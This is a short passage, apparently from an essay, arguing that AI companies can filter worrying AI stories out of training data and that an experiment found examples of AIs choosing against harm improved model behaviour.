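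This isn't a strong reason for writers to stop publishing warnings, because the companies choose their models' training data. They could remove the most worrying stories, as Kokotajlo himself recommends. The experiment suggests that adding examples of good behavior would work better, and these can still involve danger. In many of the documents that helped most, an AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it.
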